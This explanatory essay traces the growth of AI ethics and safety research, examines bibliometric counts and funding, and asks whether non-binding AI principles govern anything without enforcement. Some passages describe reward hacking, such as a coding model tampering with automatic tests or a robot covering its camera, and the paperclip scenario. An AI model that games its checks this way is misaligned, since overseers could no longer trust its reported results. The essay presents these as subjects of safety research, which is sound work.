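# The growth of AI ethics and safety research, and whether principles can govern AI without enforcement

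## What AI ethics, AI safety and governance by principles mean

AI ethics is the study of the moral and social effects of artificial intelligence systems, including whether they discriminate, how they affect privacy, whether people can understand the decisions that affect them, and who is responsible for the damage when systems go wrong. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. Both were small fields until about 2016 and have since become large ones. Over the same period, companies, governments and non-governmental bodies have published hundreds of documents about the values AI should respect.

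This history raises the question of why the research grew so much. It also raises the question of whether statements of principles, the research's best-known product, govern AI, meaning that they change how people build and use it. Critics doubt that they do, because usually nobody checks whether developers follow the principles and nothing happens to those who don't.

### Two research communities

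AI safety began as a philosophical worry. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and that work on preventing this had to happen before such a machine was built. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning this worry into an engineering agenda. AI ethics came out of an older tradition of studying how algorithms affect society. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it gained momentum once systems in everyday use had begun to cause visible, documented harm.

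A typical question in AI ethics might be whether an employer's program for sorting job applications rejects women more often than men among applicants who would have done the job well. A researcher has to define "done the job well", obtain the program's decisions and compare the two rejection rates. If she finds a gap, she will want to know whether it comes from the old hiring records the program learned from or from how the employer uses its output.

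AI safety researchers study problems such as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing its task better. For example, engineers might train a model to write software and score each attempt by the number of automatic tests it passes. The model can raise its score by writing better code or by tampering with the tests. Researchers want to know which training methods make tampering rare, even where no person will read the code. One way to find out is to set tasks whose tests can be passed only by cheating, and count how often the model passes them.

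The two examples reflect a difference that Roytburg and Miller describe. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, here the test score. Ethics researchers are more likely to trace it to society, here a history of unequal hiring, and to ask whose interests the objective served. The two fields also use different vocabularies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared their literatures and found words for catastrophic risk and for backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) only in the safety papers. Labour conditions and the environment featured much more in the ethics papers.

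Researchers disagree about how much "safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the term "Catastrophic Conception" for the narrow view that the field deals only or mainly with disasters from future systems. The paper argues instead for a definition with no sharp boundary between catastrophic and lesser harms. By that definition, a driverless car that misreads a stop sign belongs to the field as much as a superintelligence does, and safety overlaps considerably with ethics. For example, a rejected job applicant and an engineer who suspects a model of cheating both need to know why a system produced its output. Ethics researchers tend to call this problem transparency, while safety researchers tend to call it interpretability.

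Yet the two groups seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller measured this with bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations. They selected 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, first by keyword and then with a language model. Only 609 of the selected papers, or 9.5 per cent, contained keywords from both fields. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links were within one field.

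That last figure probably exaggerates the divide. The study labelled researchers by their papers, so writing a pure safety paper together moved both researchers towards the "safety" label. Another of its measures suggests a milder separation. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent if labels had been assigned at random. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

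Some of the distance between the two fields comes from disagreement. Many ethics researchers think that speculation about future disasters draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. People on the engineering side complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often give a developer nothing definite to build. Whether or not that complaint is fair to ethics research, it applies rather well to the published principles of both fields.

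### Principles, guidelines, commitments and laws

A *principle* is a general statement of a value that AI should respect, such as fairness or transparency, without specifying what anyone must do. A *guideline* is a published document that sets out principles or recommended practices. Surveys of the field count guidelines, and a single guideline usually contains several principles. A *voluntary commitment* is a specific public promise by a company, often made at a government's request, that carries no legal penalty of its own. A *law* is a rule that a court or public authority can enforce against those who break it.

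Lawyers call binding rules of this last kind hard law. They use soft law for norms without legal obligation, such as recommendations, codes of conduct and pledges. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a review for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena (2020) stress that soft law can still influence decisions in practice about as much as binding regulation.

Some organisations can adopt either binding or non-binding instruments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, can adopt a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain and may provide for monitoring. It can also adopt a Recommendation, which creates a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it. The OECD chose the weaker form for AI when it adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

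### The four parts of enforcement

Enforcement consists of four things, all of them necessary: a duty specific enough that someone can break it, someone who checks compliance, someone who decides whether a breach has occurred, and a consequence for the breach.

Transparency is the most common AI principle, present in 101 of the 116 documents that Ienca and Vayena reviewed, but it has no settled meaning. Companies tend to mean technical methods for explaining a model's output, while government bodies lean more towards audits and openness about what organisations do with data. For example, a bank might refuse 20,000 loan applications a year with the help of an AI system. If the only rule were "AI systems should be transparent", the bank could publish its source code, put up a web page about its values, or do nothing and maintain that the system was already transparent enough, and nobody could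 show that it was wrong.

A good guideline makes a principle more specific. Under the OECD text, those who run AI systems should give people plain information about the factors behind a decision, "where feasible and useful", and enough information to challenge the result. This gives a bank, for example, a fair idea of what to provide, but the bank still decides what is feasible.

Suppose a country's legislature writes a *duty*: "A lender that uses an AI system in refusing a loan must write to the applicant within 14 days, disclose the use of the system, and name the three facts about the applicant that counted most against the application." If the lender has not sent the letter by the fifteenth day, it is in breach, and an outsider with access to the file could see that.

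Applicants have no such access, and those who never learn that an AI system was involved will not notice that the letter is missing. The legislature therefore adds *monitoring*: "The lender must keep a copy of every letter. Each year, inspectors will examine 200 refusals chosen at random." If the bank leaves out one letter in fifty, the inspectors have about a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of finding at least one omission.

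Suppose the inspectors instead find a letter that gives "overall credit profile" as one of the three facts. The bank insists that this is a fact about the applicant, and the inspectors disagree. Without an *adjudicator* they could disagree indefinitely, so a further sentence gives the decision to a tribunal independent of both. Other lenders will also learn from its ruling what the duty means.

A ruling alone takes no money from the bank, though it may embarrass it. The last addition is a *consequence*: "For each missing or defective letter, the lender must pay €1,000." The size of the fine needed depends on the monitoring. Suppose a letter costs €4 to prepare and inspectors check 200 of 20,000 refusals, giving them a 1 per cent chance of catching any particular omission. If the fine were below €400, a bank that cared only about money would save on average by skipping the letters. With a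 €1,000 fine, the expected penalty for each skipped letter is €10, which is more than the €4 saved.

The finished rule applies only to lenders and letters, whereas the original principle applied to every AI system. A chatbot that passes itself off as a person violates the principle but not the rule. Because the technology changes quickly, lawmakers who write precise duties also risk regulating the wrong thing.

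One solution to this is to keep the duty fairly general and rely on the adjudicator to decide what it requires. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) allows a comparison between a law and a set of ethics guidelines. Under the EU's data protection regulation, people subject to fully automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a right to contest the outcome. "Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "transparent", but data protection authorities and courts can rule on what it requires, and the authorities can impose fines. The ethics guidelines that the paper introduces also include a transparency requirement, but the paper states that they create no new legal obligations.

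### The landmark documents

Six documents come up again and again in debates about AI principles:

- **2017:** the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 principles from a conference that this non-profit organised. They bind nobody.
- **April 2019:** the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of an expert group that the Commission set up. Not binding.
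- **May 2019:** the OECD Recommendation, from the organisation's member governments. A political commitment without legal force.
- **November 2021:** UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the member states of the UN's education, science and culture agency. They apply it "on a voluntary basis".
- **July 2023:** the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), promises by seven companies to the US government. No legal penalty.
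- **May 2024:** the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promises by 16 companies, announced jointly with South Korea. No legal penalty.

None of the six is hard law, but the wording became much more definite over the seven years. The Asilomar text covers the concerns of both research communities, from personal privacy to self-improving machines, almost entirely in terms of what "should" be the case. Its safety principle is that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", but it does not specify who would verify this.

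The White House document names seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and some of its commitments are specific enough to break. The companies promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do. Other commitments, such as helping to "address society's greatest challenges", would be very hard to break. On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In terms of the bank example, the companies had accepted some usable duties without inspectors or a tribunal.

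In Seoul the companies went further. Each promised to publish a *frontier safety framework*, a document explaining how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. The frameworks were due by the next AI summit, in France, and the deadline makes it easier to tell whether a company has broken its promise. Each company also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

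The other parts of enforcement remained weak. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with outside input. They agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others help check whether the companies keep to their frameworks. They may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. The text provides for no adjudicator or penalties. It also lets the companies change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish their reasons. There is a decent argument for allowing this, since people knew so little in 2024 about measuring such risks, but it means that a company in danger of breaking its framework can often rewrite it.

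Critics say these arrangements invite *ethics washing*, which means using ethical talk to look responsible or ward off regulation without changing conduct. Ienca and Vayena also warn that companies' conflict of interest may lead them to promote self-regulation to bypass binding rules. But a lack of penalties does not by itself prove ethics washing. Soft law can also work by shaping binding law, and the UNESCO text expressly recommends that states legislate where necessary. The OECD concluded in a 2024 review that its principles had become a significant reference for national policymaking, though it was assessing its own work. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, considered the Seoul promises an important step towards international governance and thought it obvious that regulation would have to accompany them.

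## How fast the research field has grown

One published count of AI safety research from 2017 to 2022 totals 190 papers, and another totals about 30,000. The two teams searched different databases and defined the field differently. Such choices affect how fast the field appears to grow as well as how large it appears.

### How a count is made

A researcher making a bibliometric count chooses a database, a rule for which papers to include, and a span of years. Scopus and Web of Science, the two large commercial databases, cover journals and conference proceedings but few of the preprints, reports and blog posts where much safety work appears. The span matters because a growth figure usually compares only the first year with the last, and a field that starts with ten papers needs only ninety more to grow tenfold.

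The measured size of the field depends most on the rule for including papers. Suppose a researcher finds that a hiring program rejects qualified women too often, and calls her paper "Gender bias in automated recruitment". A search for "AI safety" will probably miss it. A search for "artificial intelligence" together with "ethics" will find it only if she used both terms. A classifier trained to recognise work on the harmful side effects of AI may well find it and classify it as safety research.

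Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for the phrases "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords from 1995 to June 2025, and analysed 608 documents. They call these the "most cited", so it is unclear whether the search returned others. Two of the documents date from 2016, 45 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. In all, 81.58 per cent appeared in 2021 or later.

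That percentage is less dramatic than it sounds, because most papers are recent in any field that has grown steadily for a long time. If a field's output rises by 17 per cent a year, more than half of all its papers will be under five years old. A share of 81.58 per cent corresponds to steady growth of about 40 per cent a year (1 − 1.4⁻⁵ ≈ 0.81), which is fast but doesn't mean the field started from nothing. A phrase search also counts changes in vocabulary as growth. If people who used to write "robust" start writing "safe", the count rises even if nobody has done any new work. This may account for some of the jump after 2022.

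For AI ethics, Qiu, Cheng and Huang (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, searched Web of Science for English-language articles from 2015 to 2025 whose title, abstract or keywords contained both a term beginning with "artificial intelligen" and one beginning with "ethic". They collected 6,084. They kept only items labelled "Article" in the database, which works against conference papers, and these made up 52 per cent of Azmi and colleagues' documents.

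The search probably also returned papers that have little to do with AI ethics. *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, ranks second among journals, with 98 articles. Abstracts of its study protocols include the standard heading "Ethics and dissemination", so a plan to test an AI diagnostic tool can match the search just by mentioning a review board's approval.

*Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two databases for 2020 to 2025 and found that output on AI ethics had grown by more than 100 per cent in both, particularly between 2023 and 2024. The agreement is some evidence that the acceleration is not a quirk of one database, though both counts have the same vocabulary problem.

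### Safety research against AI research as a whole

The figure of 30,000 comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Staff at the centre labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules, many of them based on keywords, to predict which articles were safety research. It used the rules to train a classifier, which it ran on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

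ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. This includes work on explainability, unwanted bias, and methods for building a particular idea of fairness into a system, so the hiring study would count. It excludes arguments about what fairness is and most work on privacy. It also ordinarily excludes research agendas, which might rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that gave the field its engineering programme. Adding ETO's total to Qiu and colleagues' 6,084 to get a figure for "ethics and safety" would count some papers twice and miss others.

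On this definition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that output grew by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022. Researchers therefore published 4.15 times as many articles in 2022 as in 2017, equivalent to steady growth of about 33 per cent a year (4.15^(1/5) ≈ 1.33).

AI research as a whole also grew. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, the field produced about 1.2 million articles over the same period and grew by 121 per cent (a factor of 2.21), or about 17 per cent a year. Safety research grew by a factor of 4.15, so its share of AI research rose by a factor of about 1.9 (4.15 divided by 2.21).

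ETO also put safety at only about 2 per cent of AI research, but this is an average over six years and does not show that the share nearly doubled. For example, if safety had made up 100 of 10,000 articles in 2017, these growth rates would give 415 of 22,100 in 2022, a rise from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

A later edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, growth of 312 per cent, and again a share of about 2 per cent. The second window adds 2023 but drops 2017, so the difference of 15,000 between the two totals is not the output of 2023 alone.

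The newest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. For AI as a whole, ETO lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25 per cent of the total, which implies about 1.84 million articles. Safety articles therefore make up about 3 per cent of AI articles.

The national figures are a better test than the totals because they repeat the comparison within each country. Nine countries appear in both of ETO's top-ten lists, and safety research grew faster than AI research in all nine. In the United States, safety research grew by 66 per cent and AI research by 35 per cent; in China, the figures were 365 and 119 per cent. Research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, grew faster than safety research, by 886 per cent over the same years, according to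 ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

### The large conferences

AI researchers publish much of their most prominent work at a few annual conferences, where the overall number of papers has also risen quickly. Submissions to the main programme of NeurIPS, one of the largest, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That is an average increase of about 18 per cent a year.

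The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 329 papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. It uses keywords to find papers on privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. At the four general conferences among the six, however, these papers' share of accepted papers has stayed at about 8 per cent since 2019, so by this measure the field has grown because AI research as a whole has grown.

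*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) uses a narrower definition and reaches a very different result. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three of these conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. It put work on fairness, ethics and truthfulness into separate classes and limited "AI safety" to research on the most advanced models and on systems that pursue unintended goals. AI safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of the total in 2019 to 6.1 per cent in 2025 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

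The table sets these yearly counts beside those of Azmi and colleagues and of Roytburg and Miller.

| Year | Azmi and colleagues: phrase search in Scopus | Stanford HAI: responsible AI, six conferences | Roytburg and Miller: ethics and safety, twelve conferences | *How much of ML research is about AI safety*: narrow safety, three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | 329 | – | 9 |
| 2020 | 38 | 489 | 510 | 26 |
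| 2021 | 47 | 644 | 667 | 31 |
| 2022 | 45 | 696 | 938 | 48 |
| 2023 | 86 | 992 | 1,181 | 101 |
| 2024 | 198 | 1,278 | 1,871 | 370 |
| 2025 | 120 (to June) | 1,521 | 1,275 (without ICML and NeurIPS) | 744 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | 999 (without NeurIPS) |

All four counts rose between 2020 and 2024, but at very different rates. The Stanford count grew by a factor of 2.6, Roytburg and Miller's by 3.7, the phrase search by 5.2 and the narrow safety count by 14. The broad definitions include work on privacy, bias and robustness that was already well established in 2020, whereas the narrow count starts from 26 papers. The mix of topics has also changed, and security and safety is now the largest of Stanford's four categories, with 641 papers in 2025. On the whole, the broad field has grown somewhat faster than AI research, or only kept pace with it on Stanford's figures, while research on the risks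 of advanced models has grown from almost nothing to a sizeable specialism.

### How ethics and safety researchers are connected

Roytburg and Miller selected papers using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Of these papers, 2,874 contained only safety keywords and 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, so the two fields are about the same size at these conferences. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, about 50 per cent of co-authorship links would be between members of the same group. In their network of 4,564 researchers the figure was 83.1 per cent, so researchers strongly prefer to work with others in their own field.

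Roytburg and Miller's overall figure of 83.1 per cent does not count researchers who work on both safety and ethics as a separate group. They also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links stay within safety, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. These numbers fit the overall figure only if every link joins members of just two camps. (For every 100 links between the camps, there would be about 277 within safety and 215 within ethics.) Yet half of the researchers had used both vocabularies, so the calculation must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one camp.

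The study claims that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but its detailed results are about authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, the shortest co-authorship path from Ana to Chloe runs through Ben. Roytburg and Miller traced such paths between safety and ethics researchers and found that 88.1 per cent passed through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors.

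Roytburg and Miller also ran the calculation with the "safety" and "ethics" labels shuffled at random among the researchers, and the figure was still 86.4 per cent. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but small. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their subject. Deleting the best-connected authors gives somewhat better evidence that collaboration between the two fields depends on a few people. With 400 of them removed, the proportion of links within one field rises from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent, so these authors account for more than their share of the collaboration between the fields.

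A co-authorship network records who works together, so it misses cases where a safety researcher uses and cites a method from an ethics paper without working with its author. The study also leaves out journals, which publish a good deal of ethics research. Qiu and colleagues found 220 articles in *AI & Society* alone.

### People and money

No register of safety researchers exists, so estimates of their number are rough. A 2025 tally based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same method gave 300 and 100 in 2022. Some of the increase comes from covering more organisations. But the tally's year-by-year model assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded, so it overestimates the early totals and underestimates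 growth.

Outsiders cannot easily see inside companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of their staffing to suggest that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The number of people who write papers is far larger than this. Roytburg and Miller's dataset has 20,690 authors, although it covers ethics as well as safety and most of the people in it appear only once. In the narrow conference count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a traceable connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be checked had one, or 16 per cent. Even allowing for connections that the search missed, most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations.

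Funding figures are even less complete. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors in the field, reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Macroscopic Ventures was planning to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. An earlier estimate put the entire field's spending in 2017 at about $9 million. These figures are only loosely comparable, since the 2026 sums are plans and may include other causes, but the increase is too large to be explained by those differences alone.

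There is no reliable total for spending on AI safety research. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is credited in 120 of the safety papers in the narrow conference count, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. It does not disclose all its grants, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts only the public ones. Companies' internal spending on safety is also missing.

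### Quality, influence and cause

Stanford HAI cautions that the number of publications does not measure the quality of research. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, but these averages are misleading because a few papers receive most of the citations. ETO's figures imply that the most-cited 14 per cent of American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 received about two-thirds of all citations to that group. A field can therefore add thousands of papers a year without adding much that other researchers use.

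Citations also measure a paper's influence only on other researchers. If an engineer changes a product after reading a paper, Scopus doesn't record it. Scopus also counts a citation that disputes a paper the same as one that relies on it.

Yearly totals are even less useful for identifying causes. The phrase search and the narrow safety count both rose most sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But donations, staff numbers and conference submissions were rising in the same years, and the counts alone cannot separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

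## Why the field grew

AI ethics and AI safety could have grown for at least five reasons. Journalists and researchers documented harm that AI systems had done to people, philosophers argued that more advanced AI could be catastrophic, companies paid for research, governments asked for it, and AI improved very quickly. Several of these reasons applied in the same few years.

Any explanation for the field's growth rests on historical inference rather than a causal test, because we can't observe how many papers would have been published without ChatGPT. But each explanation implies when the field should have grown and who should have done the research, and we can check both against the record.

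| Explanation | When growth should come | Who should do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Documented harms | Soon after well-publicised cases | People who study bias, law and society |
| Arguments about advanced AI | Before dangerous systems exist | A small group that finds the arguments convincing, and people its donors pay |
| Company demand | When companies face criticism or need better products | Company staff, and academics with company money |
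| Government demand | After official bodies commission work or offer grants | Advisers, grant holders and government scientists |
| Leaps in capability | Within a year or two of a striking new system | AI researchers with no earlier connection to ethics or safety |

### Documented harms

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with the defendants' records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black people and 23 per cent of white people had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of black people and 48 per cent of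 white people had received a low score.

Northpointe disputed the analysis, as ProPublica acknowledged in its original story, and the reporters' own figures give the company some support. Of the defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of black people and 59 per cent of white people went on to reoffend, so such a score indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

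Both sets of figures can be right because the groups had different rates of reoffending, 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 people in group B. A program flags 50 people in A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 12 reoffend. Its flags are right 60 per cent of the time in both groups. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who do not reoffend (40 per cent), and only 8 of the 80 in B (10 per cent). When the underlying rates differ, no imperfect program can make its flags equally reliable for both groups and also give both groups the same rates of wrongful flags and missed reoffenders.

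The underlying rates are open to question because ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that police who concentrate on certain neighbourhoods will record more crime there. Some of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent may therefore come from policing.

Fairness research suited computer scientists very well because working out which kinds of fairness are compatible is a mathematical problem, although deciding which kind matters most is a moral one. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) analysed 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Fairness and machine learning dominated all other topics.

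Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) presented a second famous case, *Gender Shades*, at FAccT's first meeting that year. They tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80 and 86 per cent), so they built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

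The timing fits ethics research well, and the two cases are directly linked, since *Gender Shades* cites the COMPAS investigation as an earlier audit of an algorithm. But people had documented similar harms long before. In the 1980s a British medical school used a program that had learned from past admissions decisions, and it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. ProPublica borrowed its method from a 2006 study, which found that another risk score wrongly rated 42.7 per cent of African Americans and 27.7 per cent of white people as high risk. Neither case led to an annual conference. By 2016 far more organisations were using such programs, and it probably took both wide use and public attention for documented harms to produce a research field.

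### Arguments about advanced AI

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the case for safety research when there was little to experiment on. In his best-known thought experiment, a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. If it were intelligent enough, it might turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. It would do this because its goal leaves out everything else that people value, not because it has any ill will towards them.

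It is hard to write a doctoral thesis about a machine that does not exist. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made this easier by describing five problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Roytburg and Miller connect some of them to the earlier philosophy:

- **Negative side effects:** a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its objective mentions only dirt. This is a small version of the paperclip problem.
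- **Reward hacking:** the robot covers its camera so that it sees no dirt.
- **Scalable oversight:** people can check only a fraction of what a system does, and need to supervise the rest somehow. The same difficulty would be much worse with a superintelligence.
- **Safe exploration:** a system that learns by trial and error has to avoid disastrous trials.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** a system has to behave sensibly in conditions unlike those of its training.

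A researcher could work on any of these without an opinion on superintelligence. Those who did worry about it could often get funding through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and prioritizes preventing human extinction. The sums were still small in 2017.

The early record fits this explanation. The narrow count of safety papers at three large conferences was already rising before ChatGPT could have affected it, and over half of the 2019 papers were connected to known safety organisations or funders. The delay of several years after 2014 also fits, if donors were paying to train new researchers. But by 2026 the field was far larger, and only a small minority of papers had such connections. The arguments and the donors can explain why a small field existed by 2022, though they explain less well why so many other people then joined it.

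### Company demand

Companies have a commercial reason to fund some of this research, since few customers want a face classifier that fails on a third of dark-skinned women. They also have reputations to protect. In 2016 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI to study good practice. Google later reported publishing more than 75 papers on responsible AI in 2019 and more than 200 in 2020.

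Some critics believe that companies have shaped the field to suit themselves. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, after press reports linking smoking to lung cancer, cigarette makers ran full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it claimed to have provided more than $130 million in funding and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Yet most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and some went to projects on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

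Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto to see how many had financial ties to large technology companies. Of those who had published on AI ethics, 33 had known funding sources, and 19 of the 33 (58 per cent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Counting student funding and any past employment, including internships, raised the number to 32.

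The same data give little reason to think that companies singled out ethics researchers. Among professors working on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding (also 58 per cent) had received company money. According to Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, nearly 80 per cent of a sample of highly cited machine-learning papers from 2018–19 had some corporate connection.

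A count of financial ties also can't show that anyone reached a different conclusion because of them. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research. The tobacco companies' intentions became known through documents that emerged in litigation, and no equivalent archive exists for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla also concede that the four elite universities they studied may not be typical, and that the harm from an algorithm is harder to establish than the harm from a cigarette. Industry money can also help research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites evidence that academics with industry funding publish more and can take on more novel topics.

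Companies could change a field without corrupting any researchers. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Suppose ten academics study how to make hiring programs fairer, and ten study whether employers should use such programs at all. A company gives grants to five people in the first group and never interferes with their work. The grants help them hire students, publish more and win promotion, and their students do the same. After fifteen years, most of the field is trying to make hiring programs fairer, though nobody has changed their mind. The paper's best evidence that funders influence research comes from medicine, tobacco and soft drinks, so the size of their influence on AI ethics is unknown.

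#### The dispute over FAccT

FAccT is a good place to look for such influence because it focuses on the harm algorithms cause and has had technology companies as sponsors since it began. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that companies take part to certify their own commitment to ethics, and that the conference therefore neglects the people AI harms most.

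A 2021 FAccT paper describes an audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University audited the software. Pymetrics funded the audit and defined its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The audit tested whether each group's pass rate was at least four-fifths of the highest group's. For instance, if 50 per cent of men pass, at least 40 per cent of women must pass. The software met this standard, and Pymetrics advertised it as "independently audited".

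The auditors disclosed all these arrangements in the published paper, and the agreement gave them access to source code that outsiders do not normally see. Young and colleagues accept that an independent team might have reached the same result. But they doubt that a paper contradicting the company's claims would have appeared, and they object that the auditors never questioned whether the four-fifths rule was an adequate definition of fairness.

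FAccT commissioned its own inquiry into sponsorship. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, found that companies had provided 71 per cent of the $365,000 in sponsorship for 2022, equal to about a third of the conference's costs. They also found that 18 of the 72 members of FAccT's steering committee had ties to companies that often act as sponsors. The review reasonably defends taking the money. Without any sponsorship, registration fees would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of essential costs, and higher fees would keep out students and people from poorer countries. Many charitable foundations got their money from industry anyway, and a conference that turns to them may be competing with campaign groups that need the money more.

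FAccT's policy gives sponsors no say in which papers the conference accepts. It published the attack by Young and colleagues, which it would be unlikely to do if companies controlled it outright. Young and colleagues would answer that critics who publish there make the conference look more independent than it is. Laufer and colleagues found similar worries about industry among FAccT's participants, but only 60 of the 918 people they contacted replied, so the survey cannot show how common those worries are.

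#### Timnit Gebru and Google

The best-known conflict over company research involved Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*. She had moved from Microsoft to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team on ethical AI. In 2020 she co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, which Google was developing. Google wanted her to withdraw the paper. She left in December. Google said that the paper fell short of its standards and that it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said that Google had fired her. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe her departure as a firing. Mitchell left the following February. Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit* (2021) reported that Google had "allegedly forced out" both women.

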